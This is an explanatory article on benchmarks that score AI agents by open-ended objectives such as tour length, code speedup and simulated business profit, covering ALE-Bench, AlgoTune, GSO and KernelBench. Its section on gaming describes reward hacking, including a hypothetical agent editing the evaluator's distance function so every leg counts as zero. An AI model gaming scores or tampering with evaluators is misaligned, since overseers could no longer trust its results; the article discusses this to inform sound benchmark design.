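# Benchmarks that score AI agents on scientific and economic objectives

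## What it means to score an agent by an objective

An objective-scored benchmark tests AI agents by having them make a quantity as large or as small as possible, such as the length of a delivery route, the running time of a program or the bank balance of a simulated shop. It often has no pass mark, and for many tasks nobody knows the best possible result. Researchers rank agents by how much each one improves the quantity. An agent here is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that works in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line or email, and sees the result of each step before taking the next.

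### A route and a bug

The delivery route comes from *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), which turned past programming contests from the Japanese site AtCoder into a benchmark. The problem supplies a large set of orders, each with a pickup point and a drop-off point on a grid. The contestant writes a program that chooses a fixed number of orders and plans a tour that starts and ends at the depot and reaches each pickup before its drop-off. The program gets two seconds of computing time per input. Its score is the length of the tour, and shorter is better.

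SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, gives the agent a reported fault in a popular Python project. The agent edits the code, and a test suite runs. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. A clumsy repair that passes gets the same score as an elegant one. The route task also calls for code, but there the agent can still improve its score after its first working answer.

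The evaluator is the program or simulation that checks whether a result is valid and computes its score. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a budget. The budget limits time, money, attempts or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). As Anthropic points out, testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a harness together. A better harness can raise the score even if the model stays the same.

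A run is one complete attempt by one agent. Results vary between runs even under identical conditions. For example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed in three runs in a row only about 42% of the time. Published scores are therefore usually averages over a few runs.

### The general form

*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, gives a definition that also fits the route. A task consists of a context that the agent may read but not change, a starting solution x₀, and an evaluator. For any candidate solution x, the evaluator returns two values:

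- v(x), which is 1 if x satisfies every hard constraint and 0 if it does not;
- s(x), a score where higher is better, which counts only if v(x) = 1.

The agent has a budget of B evaluations. At each step t it proposes a candidate xₜ, having seen all its earlier candidates and their results. Its final result is the best valid score it found:

S = max { s(xₜ) : 0 ≤ t ≤ B and v(xₜ) = 1 }

Invalid candidates use up budget like any others. The starting solution is always valid, so an agent can never finish below it.

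Suppose an agent has a budget of four for a small delivery problem. The score is the negative of the tour's length, so shorter tours score higher. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | Length | v(x) | Best valid tour so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀: orders in the sequence listed | 120 km | 1 | 120 km |
| x₁: always drive to the nearest permitted stop | 104 km | 1 | 104 km |
| x₂: drops off one parcel before collecting it | 81 km | 0 | 104 km |
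| x₃: the same idea with the sequence repaired | 97 km | 1 | 97 km |
| x₄: a last rearrangement | 99 km | 1 | 97 km |

The result is 97 km. The fourth candidate was worse, but this didn't affect the result because only the best valid candidate counts. The 81 km tour was invalid, so it earned nothing, but it still used a quarter of the budget. With a budget of one, the same agent would have finished at 104 km, so a comparison between two agents means little unless both had the same budget. The result also depends heavily on v(x). If the evaluator hadn't checked that pickups precede drop-offs, the invalid 81 km tour would have won.

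In a simulated business, the candidate is the whole history of the agent's decisions over a simulated year or so, and the agent cannot go back and submit a better one.

### Four yardsticks

A tour of 97 km can be judged good or bad only by comparing it with another tour. The baseline is the reference result that a score is compared with, and benchmark designers usually take it from one of four sources.

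A benchmark can score an agent against a reference program, such as a library function or an expert's solution. *Frontier-Eng*, for instance, scores a financial portfolio planning task against the answer from a standard optimisation library. A benchmark can also compare the agent with human contestants. Imajuku and colleagues place each agent on the ranking of the original contest, which typically drew around 1,000 people.

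An estimated optimum is a harder target for the agent. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, the score is the bank balance after a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Headroom is the gap between the best score so far and such an estimate. It is only as reliable as the estimate, which here is a judgement, not a proven limit.

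The last point of comparison is a policy that does nothing or follows a simple fixed rule. *Frontier-Eng*'s data-centre task starts from a controller that postpones no computing work, applies minimum cooling and never uses the battery. Almost any sensible plan performs slightly better than this controller.

Here is the 97 km tour against invented values for all four:

| Yardstick | Value | How 97 km looks |
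|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (the starting tour) | 120 km | 19% shorter |
| Median human contestant | 101 km | in the better half of the field |
| Expert's reference program | 90 km | 8% longer |
| Estimated optimum | 84 km | 13 km of headroom |

The same result can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash. Three models look like capable managers because they finished above the starting balance in their best runs, while most others struggled to avoid bankruptcy. Yet every model finished below a rule-based policy that used no language model.

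Designers often combine two reference points in one score. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's improvement over the starting solution by the expert's. For the route this gives (97 − 120) / (90 − 120), or about 0.77, so the agent achieved about three quarters of the expert's improvement. An agent can score above 1 on route-like problems because the expert's solution comes from a good rule-of-thumb search method, and Li and colleagues distinguish it from the true optimum that industrial solvers can find.

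Averages over many tasks raise another difficulty, because one task with enormous scores can swamp the others. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that under the simple ratio the top 5% of *ALE-Bench* tasks supplied 79% of the total score. They propose logarithms instead:

log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the measured quantity, J_base the baseline and J_ref the stronger reference. The result is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference, whatever the unit, and is limited to the range from 0 to 3. The route then scores about 0.74, almost the same as before, but across *ALE-Bench* the share of the top tasks falls from 79% to 11%. The choice of formula can therefore change a ranking even when the agents did the same things.

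### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

A delivery firm wants parcels to arrive on time at low cost. Tour length on a grid is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. The trouble with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

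*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this. The simplest is noise. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest score also selects for lucky error. An agent that times a hundred versions of a program on a busy computer and keeps the fastest is partly selecting for a version that happened to run when the computer was less busy. Every inexact metric has this problem, but held-out evaluation, which scores the agent on cases it could not see while it worked, limits the damage. *ALE-Bench*, for example, lets the agent test its program on public inputs but computes the final score in a private evaluation.

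Their second mechanism appears at extreme values of the metric. Shorter tours may save fuel across the ordinary range, but the very shortest may use more because they all pass through the city centre at rush hour. In the third, an intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades by altering the grade book. The last involves someone else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, perhaps only a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them.

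Manheim and Garrabrant add that the size of the effect depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. A benchmark score that tracked the designers' goal well enough when agents were weak may therefore stop tracking it when they are strong, even if the test stays the same.

### Three kinds of gaming

Gaming, which researchers also call reward hacking, means raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides it into two kinds, interfering with the process that computes the reward and exploiting a mistake in what that process rewards. Benchmarks that include other parties, such as customers and competitors, need a third category.

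The crudest way to game an objective is to tamper with the evaluator. For example, the route-planning agent could find the file with the distance function and edit it so that every leg counts as zero kilometres. The measured distance would fall to zero without the tour getting any shorter, so the score would no longer measure anything.

An agent that exploits a gap in the score does not tamper with the evaluator or break any written rule. Suppose the evaluator measures distance in straight lines, and the agent picks orders that face each other across a river with no bridge. The tour is valid and its length is computed correctly, but the plan is useless to the firm because the proxy left out the river. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of such episodes from AI research, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and might push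 things under the tables.

The remaining kind is harm to parties whom the score does not count. Suppose the agent saves two real kilometres by sending lorries down a lane beside a primary school. The firm gets the saving it measured, but the traffic harms the neighbours. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) traced the problem to objectives that cover one aspect of a large environment and so give no weight to the rest. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, for example, will probably knock over a vase in its way. *Be Considerate* (2021) focuses on other agents, since the same side effect can be good for one and bad for another. Whether this is gaming in the strict sense depends on what the designers wanted. It is success if they wanted profit by any means, but most would say they wanted profit from honest trade and left the honesty condition out of the objective.

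The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Frontier-Eng* uses read-only evaluator files, which prevent an agent from editing the distance function but don't help if that function doesn't account for the river. A better distance measure would solve the river problem but would still leave the lorries beside the school.

None of this requires bad intent or an instruction to cheat. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) concludes that every available action that can raise the score is part of the effective task, whether or not the designers intended it. Unexpected behavior is not always gaming. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but its solution served the customer better than the expected one.

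### Why designers moved to open-ended scores

Pass/fail tests with fixed answers become less useful as models improve, even though they may seem safer given these hazards. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest level observed on it. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined, and more often in older ones.

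Dong and colleagues found that the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified scored within 3.6 percentage points of one another in September 2026, too close to distinguish statistically. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing solutions, an error far larger than the gaps between agents next to each other in the ranking.

Pass/fail scoring also discards information that the evaluator already has. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, is to speed up a database query. The test measures the running time but reports only whether it meets a threshold. When Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 such tasks and kept the measurements, they found differences between three models that had tied on pass/fail. On a portfolio calculation that all three passed every time, Claude Opus 5 reached a median speed-up of 10.9 times and the other two reached 1.3 times.

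On *ALE-Bench*, a pass mark hides differences between models whether it is set low or high. When the bar is the median human, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten are indistinguishable. Raising the bar to the contest winner leaves 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 with a score of zero on every problem. The plain contest score splits the top ten into three groups and still ranks the older models.

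Dong and colleagues found that open-ended scoring, which gives credit for results above the reference, helps mainly where the pass mark no longer separates agents. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science contests graded by medals, it made the ranking of agents less clear than the medals had. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues against retiring a test once accuracy levels off. Its example is CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computations. A study of the agents' logs on that test found 20 tasks with exploitable shortcuts.

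Still, a pass mark no longer separates the leading agents once they all clear it. Imajuku and colleagues chose contest problems whose true optimum is out of reach, so that scores can keep rising and separating agents after the agents outscore the best human contestants.

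## Programming contests without a known best answer

The problems in *ALE-Bench* come from AtCoder's Heuristic Contests, which run 10 to 18 times a year. Each contest has one new optimisation problem, for example in routing, scheduling or puzzle-solving. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two, and contestants can keep submitting better programs until time runs out. In June 2025 AtCoder and the Japanese AI company Sakana AI turned 40 of the 49 rated contests held by then into the benchmark, so that AI agents could attempt the same problems, with the same test inputs, as the original contestants.

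### How an attempt works

When an attempt begins, the benchmark software starts a clock set to the length of the original contest. The agent can then do four things:

1. Read the problem statement.
2. Run its program on 50 public inputs, or on further inputs that it creates with the contest's own generator. The software returns the score on each input, the running time and any error messages.
3. Draw the program's output with a visualiser, for instance as a route on a map.
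4. Submit one final program. This ends the attempt and starts the private evaluation, on inputs that the agent has not seen.

Short contests typically have hundreds of these hidden inputs and long ones have thousands, produced by the same generator as the public inputs. An agent can therefore prepare for this kind of input, but it gains nothing by memorising answers to the 50 public cases.

The software then finds where the program's total score would have ranked in the original contest and converts that rank into a figure called performance, which usually lies between 0 and 3500. The method resembles Elo, the rating system for chess players, and accounts for both the rank and who else entered. It puts problems scored in different units, such as distances and numbers of fish, on a common scale. It also compares the program with serious opponents, some of whom solve such problems for a living.

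The scale has a ceiling. A program that beats the human winner by 1% and one that beats the winner by 20% would both rank first, so they would get the same performance. To separate agents at that level, researchers have to compare raw scores on each problem.

### Planning 50 deliveries in two seconds

The delivery problem described earlier is ahc006, from a four-hour contest in November 2021. The map is a square with sides of 800 units and the depot at its centre. The program chooses exactly 50 of the 1,000 orders, which gives it 100 stops to visit. It can carry any number of orders at once, and it measures distance parallel to the sides of the square, as on a street grid. If the whole tour has length T, the score for that input is

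10⁸ / (1000 + T), rounded to a whole number.

A contestant's total is the sum of the scores on 100 inputs, and a single invalid answer reduces the total to zero. Under this formula, shortening a tour by a given distance adds more points when the tour is already short. Cutting a tour from 11,000 units to 10,000 adds 758 points, while cutting it from 6,000 to 5,000 adds 2,381.

The ahc006 problem statement gives every coordinate, the distance rule and the exact scoring formula. A real delivery firm would first have to find out which roads are open and which customers are at home, and then decide how much a late parcel matters compared with a litre of fuel. The contest organisers did all of that work in advance, so a high score is little evidence that an agent could do it.

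What remains is still hard. There are roughly 10²⁰⁰ possible plans, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, so no program can check them all. Contestants often use simulated annealing, a search method that makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a change for the worse. On ahc006 it could work like this:

1. Build a first valid tour, for example from 50 orders whose pickup and drop-off points both lie near the depot.
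2. Make a small random change, such as moving one stop to another place in the sequence or exchanging a chosen order for an unchosen one. Undo the change if a drop-off now comes before its pickup.
3. Calculate Δ, the change in the tour's length. Keep the change if the tour has become no longer.
4. If the tour has become longer, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/τ). Here τ is the "temperature", a setting that the program controls.
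5. Lower τ slightly and go back to step 2. Just before the two seconds are over, output the shortest tour found so far.

If a change adds 50 units to the tour, the program keeps it 61% of the time at a temperature of 100 and less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 10. The search therefore explores widely at first and rarely accepts a longer tour later, when the temperature is low.

The wandering helps because some improvements need several steps. For example, a tour might make a long detour to the north-east corner to serve three orders. Exchanging one of them for an order elsewhere adds some distance and doesn't remove the detour, since the other two still require it. The tour becomes shorter only after the third exchange. A program that accepts only improvements would never make the first exchange, so it would be stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no single small change can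 improve.

Once a contestant has a working version, much of the progress comes from fitting more and better steps into the two seconds. Moving one stop affects only a few of the tour's 101 legs, so a program can calculate Δ from those legs alone. Speed isn't scored directly, but a faster program can try many more changes. A contestant can also add larger changes, such as replacing a whole group of neighbouring orders, or adjust how quickly the temperature falls.

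### Average performance and contest rating

Imajuku and colleagues first tested 22 models in a nearly one-shot setting. Each model wrote one program and could try again, up to five programs in total, only if errors prevented scoring. OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, did best, with an average performance of 1044, below the human average of 1260. But when the researchers calculated AtCoder's official contest rating from the same results, o3 scored 1456, above the human average of 1414.

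The two measures disagree because AtCoder designed its rating for people who choose which contests to enter. The company wants to encourage risky strategies and to discourage contestants from submitting only when they expect a high rank. A very good result therefore raises the rating a lot, while a poor one does little harm.

Suppose contestant A has a performance of 1200 in each of four contests, and contestant B has 2000, 900, 900 and 800. B's average is 1150, slightly below A's. If a simplified, invented rating formula gives half the weight to the best result, a quarter to the next and an eighth to each of the others, A still has 1200, but B rises to about 1438.

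The models' results were uneven, like B's. After four hours of revising its programs with feedback from test runs, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini reached a rating of 2104, in the top 11.8% of human contestants. It performed at 2400 or above on 5% of the problems, slightly more often than people with similar ratings did. But it reached 1600 on only 32.5% of the problems, compared with 56.2% for those people. Its average performance was 1520, in the top 22.3%.

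Imajuku and colleagues recommend the average for AI systems. Every agent attempts the same problems, so the measure doesn't need to discourage selective entry, and with an average, one exceptional result can't hide a series of weak ones. They also suggest looking at the whole distribution, because an average of 1500 could come from consistent scores or from a mix of very high and very low ones.

### The harness and the number of attempts

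These figures depend heavily on the software around the model. Imajuku and colleagues built ALE-Agent, a harness designed for heuristic contests, and tested it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a ten-problem subset. Its prompts tell the model to look for faster code, better annealing steps or a way to use beam search, which builds solutions piece by piece while keeping several promising partial ones. The harness also repeatedly picks the best program so far and has the model write 30 variants of it in parallel.

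| Harness around Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average performance | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a general-purpose coding harness | 903 | $3 |
| ALE-Agent, basic version | 1167 | $8 |
| with contest advice and extra revision | 1264 | $11 |
| with 30 variants at a time as well | 1879 | $100 |

The same model moved from the bottom fifth of human contestants to the top 7%. Most of the gain came with the wide search, which produced about 1,000 programs per problem, more than a person could write even in two weeks. OpenHands scored low partly because it often stopped before the available time ran out.

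The full version of ALE-Agent averaged 2285 on problems from short contests and 1474 on those from long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that agents can do well on short problems by making many attempts, but find it harder to match the more sophisticated ideas that people develop over a week or two. However, all the agents stopped after four hours, even on problems for which the human contestants had up to 15 days, so a lack of time could also explain the lower average on long contests.

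### Later models and old problems

Models have improved a lot since then. On AHC039, a 2024 contest problem about fishing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Max scored 589,508 points, 4% more than the first-place human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 549,790, 3% less than that contestant.

Both figures come from Sakana AI's public *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), where models revise their programs within several fixed budgets. For the smallest budget, the leaderboard takes 15 programs from a model and enters the one with the median score on 50 local cases. The entry therefore represents a typical attempt and depends less on luck than the best of 15 would. A larger budget doesn't always help much, and on AHC039 Claude Opus 5 gained only 1.2% when its cost rose from $1.80 to $47.50.

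A Stanford database covers 102 models on the same problems but records only whether each program was valid, meaning that it ran and followed the rules. On that measure, o4-mini, released in April 2025, scores 98%, and the much newer Claude Fable 5 scores 96%. Models now differ on these problems in the quality of their answers rather than in whether their programs are valid.

All 40 problems date from before May 2025, so a model's training data may include them and contestants' published solutions. To check for this, Imajuku and colleagues plotted each model's performance against the contest dates and found no notable change around the date when its training data ended. An AtCoder organiser also read the 12 programs that had reached a performance of 2000 or more after revision, and found none that closely resembled a human submission. These results are reassuring for the models of early 2025,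 but the first check doesn't work for models with more recent training data, because the benchmark has no problems from after their cut-off.

### Instructed values on a fishing problem

An experiment on how much an agent's instructions matter also uses AHC039. The input is a map of mackerel and sardines. The program draws one closed net with horizontal and vertical sides and a limited total length. The score is the number of mackerel inside the net minus the number of sardines inside it, plus one, with a minimum of zero.

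In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program for this problem over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. The agent's only memory between sessions was the files it had saved. In each session it read its instructions and the log of earlier work, chose one change, tested it and saved the result. The researchers kept the contest's 150 official hidden inputs outside the agent's workspace and used them to score the saved programs afterwards.

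Only a short passage in the instructions differed between groups of runs. It described one of four types of value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values:

- Openness to change told the agent to keep several approaches alive and to prefer a bold rewrite to a safe adjustment.
- Conservation told it to take the smallest well-tested step and to treat a solved problem as finished.
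- Self-enhancement told it to beat the standing record.
- Self-transcendence told it to work for everyone's benefit and write code that people could follow.

One control group read a single sentence stating that it had no inherent values. Another read a placebo of similar length about pleasures such as winter coastlines and the smell of rain. Each group had ten runs.

| Instruction | Mean score | Compared with no values |
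|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | +3.9% |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | +1.7% |
| No values | 550,220 | – |
| Placebo | 549,616 | −0.1% |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | −0.6% |
| Conservation | 511,544 | −7.0% |

Only openness and conservation differed significantly from the group without values, and all ten openness runs beat every conservation run. All the conservation runs kept a search method based on columns of the map, while all the openness runs moved to more flexible methods that search over individual cells or cut the map as a network. Conservation seems to have scored lower partly because it kept the agent on a method that could not score as high.

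Those two groups differ by about 60,000 points, while GPT-6 Astra Max and Claude Opus 5 differ by about 40,000 on the leaderboard. Three bullet points of instructions appear to have moved the score at least as much as a change of model did, though the comparison is loose because the budgets differ.

The openness runs also beat the human winner's score of 566,997 points, by 0.9% on average. Liang and colleagues rightly list that score as not directly comparable. The winner had four hours, while the agent had up to seven and a half and began with a working program. The agent made no recorded web searches, but the winner's account of the solution has been online since 2024, and the agent's model could have learned from it during training.

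Across the study's six coding tasks, openness did best on average and conservation worst, but bolder agents did not always do better. Openness gave no advantage in the number-puzzle game 2048, and its benefit over conservation disappeared with Claude Haiku, a cheaper model. When the researchers let the agent rewrite its own values on the fishing problem, the differences between groups shrank to about a third of their original size.

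### Live contests

Live contests use previously unpublished problems, so agents can't have trained on them as they could have on old ones. Several agents have entered live contests with AtCoder's permission.

| Contest | Agent | Length | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC046, 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 154th, in the top 16% |
| AHC047, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 21st of more than 1,000 |
| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | OpenAI's model | 10 hours | 2nd, behind one of 12 humans |
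| AHC058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 1st, ahead of 804 humans |
| World Tour Finals, 2026 | OpenAI's system | 2 days | 1st |

In AHC047, ALE-Agent used an approximation to speed up its score calculations and added more varied annealing steps, which took it from 82nd place to 21st. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program perhaps a dozen times in four hours, while ALE-Agent produces hundreds or thousands of candidates. But the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how slow its code was, and kept refining parts that hardly affected the score. It also struggled on problems that didn't suit simulated annealing.

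The World Tour Finals bring a small group of the world's best contestants to Tokyo. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) dates the ten-hour contest to 16 July and gives separate exhibition standings that include OpenAI, which also sponsored the event. OpenAI's model ran without human help and led for most of the day, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) reports a margin of about 9.5%. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI confirmed the result and said this was, as far as it knew, the first top-three placing for an AI model in a premier coding or mathematics contest.

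Five months later ALE-Agent won AHC058. Contestants had to plan 500 steps of investment in a hierarchy of machines, where the lowest level produces apples and each higher level builds the machines below it. The difficulty was choosing which line of machines to build up, because small changes to a finished plan rarely lead from one good overall strategy to another. The organisers expected contestants to compare broad strategies first and then refine the best ones with annealing. ALE-Agent did both in a single annealing search, which made the usual small changes but also rebuilt large parts of the plan, so it could switch strategy midway.

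Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to do badly because he thought a high score required insight from experiments. He told Sakana AI that he saw no sign of such insight in the agent's logs. Instead, the agent had tried a huge number of promising variations and found an annealing method he hadn't anticipated. It made almost 4,800 calls to two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and cost about $1,300. The result is strong evidence that an agent can find an unexpected and better method for a new problem, but weaker evidence that it needs as few attempts as a person does. It also comes from only one problem. Across all its contests, ALE-Agent's rating corresponded to 66th place among active contestants.

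AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) announced an extra prize of 600,000 yen for any contestant who took first place and beat OpenAI's agent. The final ranking used new inputs, so tuning a program to the provisional results would have gained little. The organisers chose a problem that they thought would favour humans, but nobody won the extra prize. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

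## Suites that reward faster code

In AtCoder's contests every program gets the same computing time, and the quality of its answer decides the score. Other suites fix the answer and score the time. The agent receives a reference program and must write a replacement that returns the same output sooner. The basic measure is the speedup:

speedup = running time of the reference / running time of the replacement

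If the reference takes 12 seconds and the replacement takes 3, the speedup is 4. In the notation used earlier, v(x) is 1 when the outputs agree, and s(x) is the speedup. Two correct numerical programs rarely match in the last decimal place, so the evaluator has to accept small differences. An agent can sometimes gain speed by producing less accurate results that stay within that tolerance.

### AlgoTune

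AlgoTune consists of 154 numerical tasks from mathematics, physics, computer science and machine learning. According to Epoch AI, domain experts contributed the tasks, which include file compression, encryption and the singular value decomposition, a way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts. The reference programs use popular Python libraries such as SciPy for scientific computing, scikit-learn for machine learning and CVXPY for convex optimisation, where every local optimum is also a global one.

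A harness called AlgoTuner runs the agent in a loop:

1. The agent edits its program.
2. It runs the program and profiles it, which means measuring how much time each part takes.
3. It checks whether the output is correct, using held-out tests.
4. The harness keeps the fastest valid version so far, and the loop repeats until the budget for that task runs out.

Profiling matters because optimizing the wrong code saves little time. If one function takes 90% of the running time, doubling the speed of everything else saves only 5%.

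An agent can beat these libraries, even though specialists have tuned many of their routines for years, because a library has to handle many kinds of problem. CVXPY, for example, lets a user write an optimisation problem almost as it would look on paper, then translates it into a form that a solver accepts. A program written for one kind of problem can skip the translation.

A Stanford database has AlgoTune results for 18 models and does not classify the benchmark as saturated. However, the database's version, AIMS's *AlgoTune*, records each result as 1 if the program is at least as fast as the reference and 0 otherwise. A program that only matches the reference's speed therefore gets the same score as one that runs 50 times faster.

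### Why AlgoTune uses a harmonic mean

AlgoTune's headline score is the harmonic mean of the speedups on all tasks. For n tasks with speedups s₁ to sₙ, it is

H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Suppose an agent achieves no speedup on two tasks and a tenfold speedup on a third. The arithmetic mean of 1, 1 and 10 is 4, which suggests that the agent typically makes programs four times faster. The harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.1), or about 1.43.

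The lower figure is the speedup for the whole batch if each reference program takes the same time. If each takes one second, the three together take 3 seconds. The agent's versions take 1, 1 and 0.1 seconds, or 2.1 seconds in all, so the batch runs 1.43 times faster. Even an infinite speedup on the third task would raise the score only to 1.5, while raising the speedups on the other two from 1 to 1.5 would lift it to 2.09. An agent therefore does better by making progress on many tasks than by greatly speeding up one.

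The harmonic mean has the opposite weakness, because one very bad result can dominate it. If an agent doubles the speed on nine tasks but makes the tenth program ten times slower, the harmonic mean is 0.69, as though the agent had made the code slower overall. A harness can prevent this by using the reference program whenever the agent finds nothing faster.

SWE-fficiency, a suite of 498 optimisation tasks in real software projects, has a practical problem because its scoring rule weights the worst results heavily. The July 2026 audit *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* found that the rule gave the worst ten tasks between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight, so a leaderboard position can depend mostly on about 2% of the tasks.

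### GSO and the human expert's speedup

Whereas an AlgoTune task is a single well-defined computation, GSO (Global Software Optimization) gives the agent an entire software project. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues searched the histories of ten projects for changes by human developers that made the code faster, and turned 102 of them into tasks. The agent gets the project as it was before the change, along with a script that shows a typical use, and has to make that use faster without changing what the software does. About 60% of the tasks require edits outside Python, often in lower-level languages such as C.

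An agent solves a task if its version passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the speedup that the human developer's own change achieved. If the developer cut a running time from 10 seconds to 2, a speedup of 5, the agent needs a speedup of at least 4.75, which means finishing in about 2.1 seconds. A version that takes 2.3 seconds fails, although it removes most of the delay, and one that takes half a second gets no more credit than one that takes 2.1.

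GSO's main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt. GSO applies a 95% threshold to a continuous measurement to decide whether a task is solved. Its leaderboard lets readers change this threshold and has a separate column that penalises detected cheating.

In 2025 the best model in GSO's original tests solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, and only about 15% with ten attempts per task. A winter update from GSO (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in second place. The newer models explored the code earlier and tested their changes in shorter cycles, while older ones had often patched symptoms or stuck with their first idea. Both companies have since released stronger models, so 25% is a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026.

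Raw speedups depend on the computer, and the comparison with a human is meant to correct for this. *GSO* (2025) argues that a test of whether an agent matches the expert depends less on the machine. The comparison helps less than one would hope. When the July audit replayed the human changes on four common types of Google Cloud machine, only 39 of the 102 GSO changes met the benchmark's own validity rules every time. In a third suite, SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 did, because many of its human changes barely affected the running time.

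*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* also reports that at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the human on 85.3% of the reliably replayable tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency. This is compatible with the 25% figure because it credits the best of ten submissions on each task. It is also weak evidence about GSO, since 411 of the 450 tasks come from SWE-fficiency. The two suites rank agents differently. Among eight submissions that appear on both, the order differs for 9 of the 28 possible pairs.

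### Kernels for graphics processors

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that run most AI models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Good kernels are hard to write because the chip performs thousands of calculations at once and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

KernelBench is a widely used test of how well agents write faster code. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), it has 250 workloads written in PyTorch, the standard library for building AI models, at three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations and whole models. The agent must write kernels that give the same output faster. The metric fast_p is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. In early 2025, the best model in a single attempt, DeepSeek-R1, scored 12% on fast₁ at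 the first level.

Models have become much better at this. In September 2026, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal tested five model configurations on first-level problems (*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*). A frontier model wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the 56 problems and achieved verified speedups on 22 (39%), with a median speedup of 1.235×. The best open-weight model got 30.4% correct and beat PyTorch on three problems.

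Those gains shrink a great deal in a real workload, because a faster kernel speeds up only its own share of the running time. If an operation takes 10% of the total and becomes 1.235 times faster, the whole program finishes 1.9% sooner. Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads and found that the kinds of operations models could improve took 8.9% to 58.2% of the time. Transformers, the design behind language models, spend 80–86% of their time on matrix multiplication and attention routines that experts have already optimised. A realistic improvement there is about 1%. Recommendation systems offer more room for improvement, and the researchers project an overall gain of 8.63% on 12 kernel problems drawn from them.

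*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports a harsher result against a stronger PyTorch baseline. PyTorch can multiply matrices in a format called TF32, which keeps about three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven for ordinary 32-bit numbers. If the baseline uses full precision, a kernel can run faster just by using lower precision. When the researchers let PyTorch use TF32 too and added hidden tests, none of seven frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved an average speedup above 1 at any level.

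This is consistent with the 22 verified speedups, because an agent can beat PyTorch on two problems in five and still be slower on average. Faster code can also use more memory, which the score doesn't count. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

The choice of average also affects scores here. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares published methods and reports that a system called KernelBlaster has an arithmetic mean speedup of 10.2 on second-level problems but a geometric mean of 2.6, because a few very large speedups account for most of the arithmetic mean.

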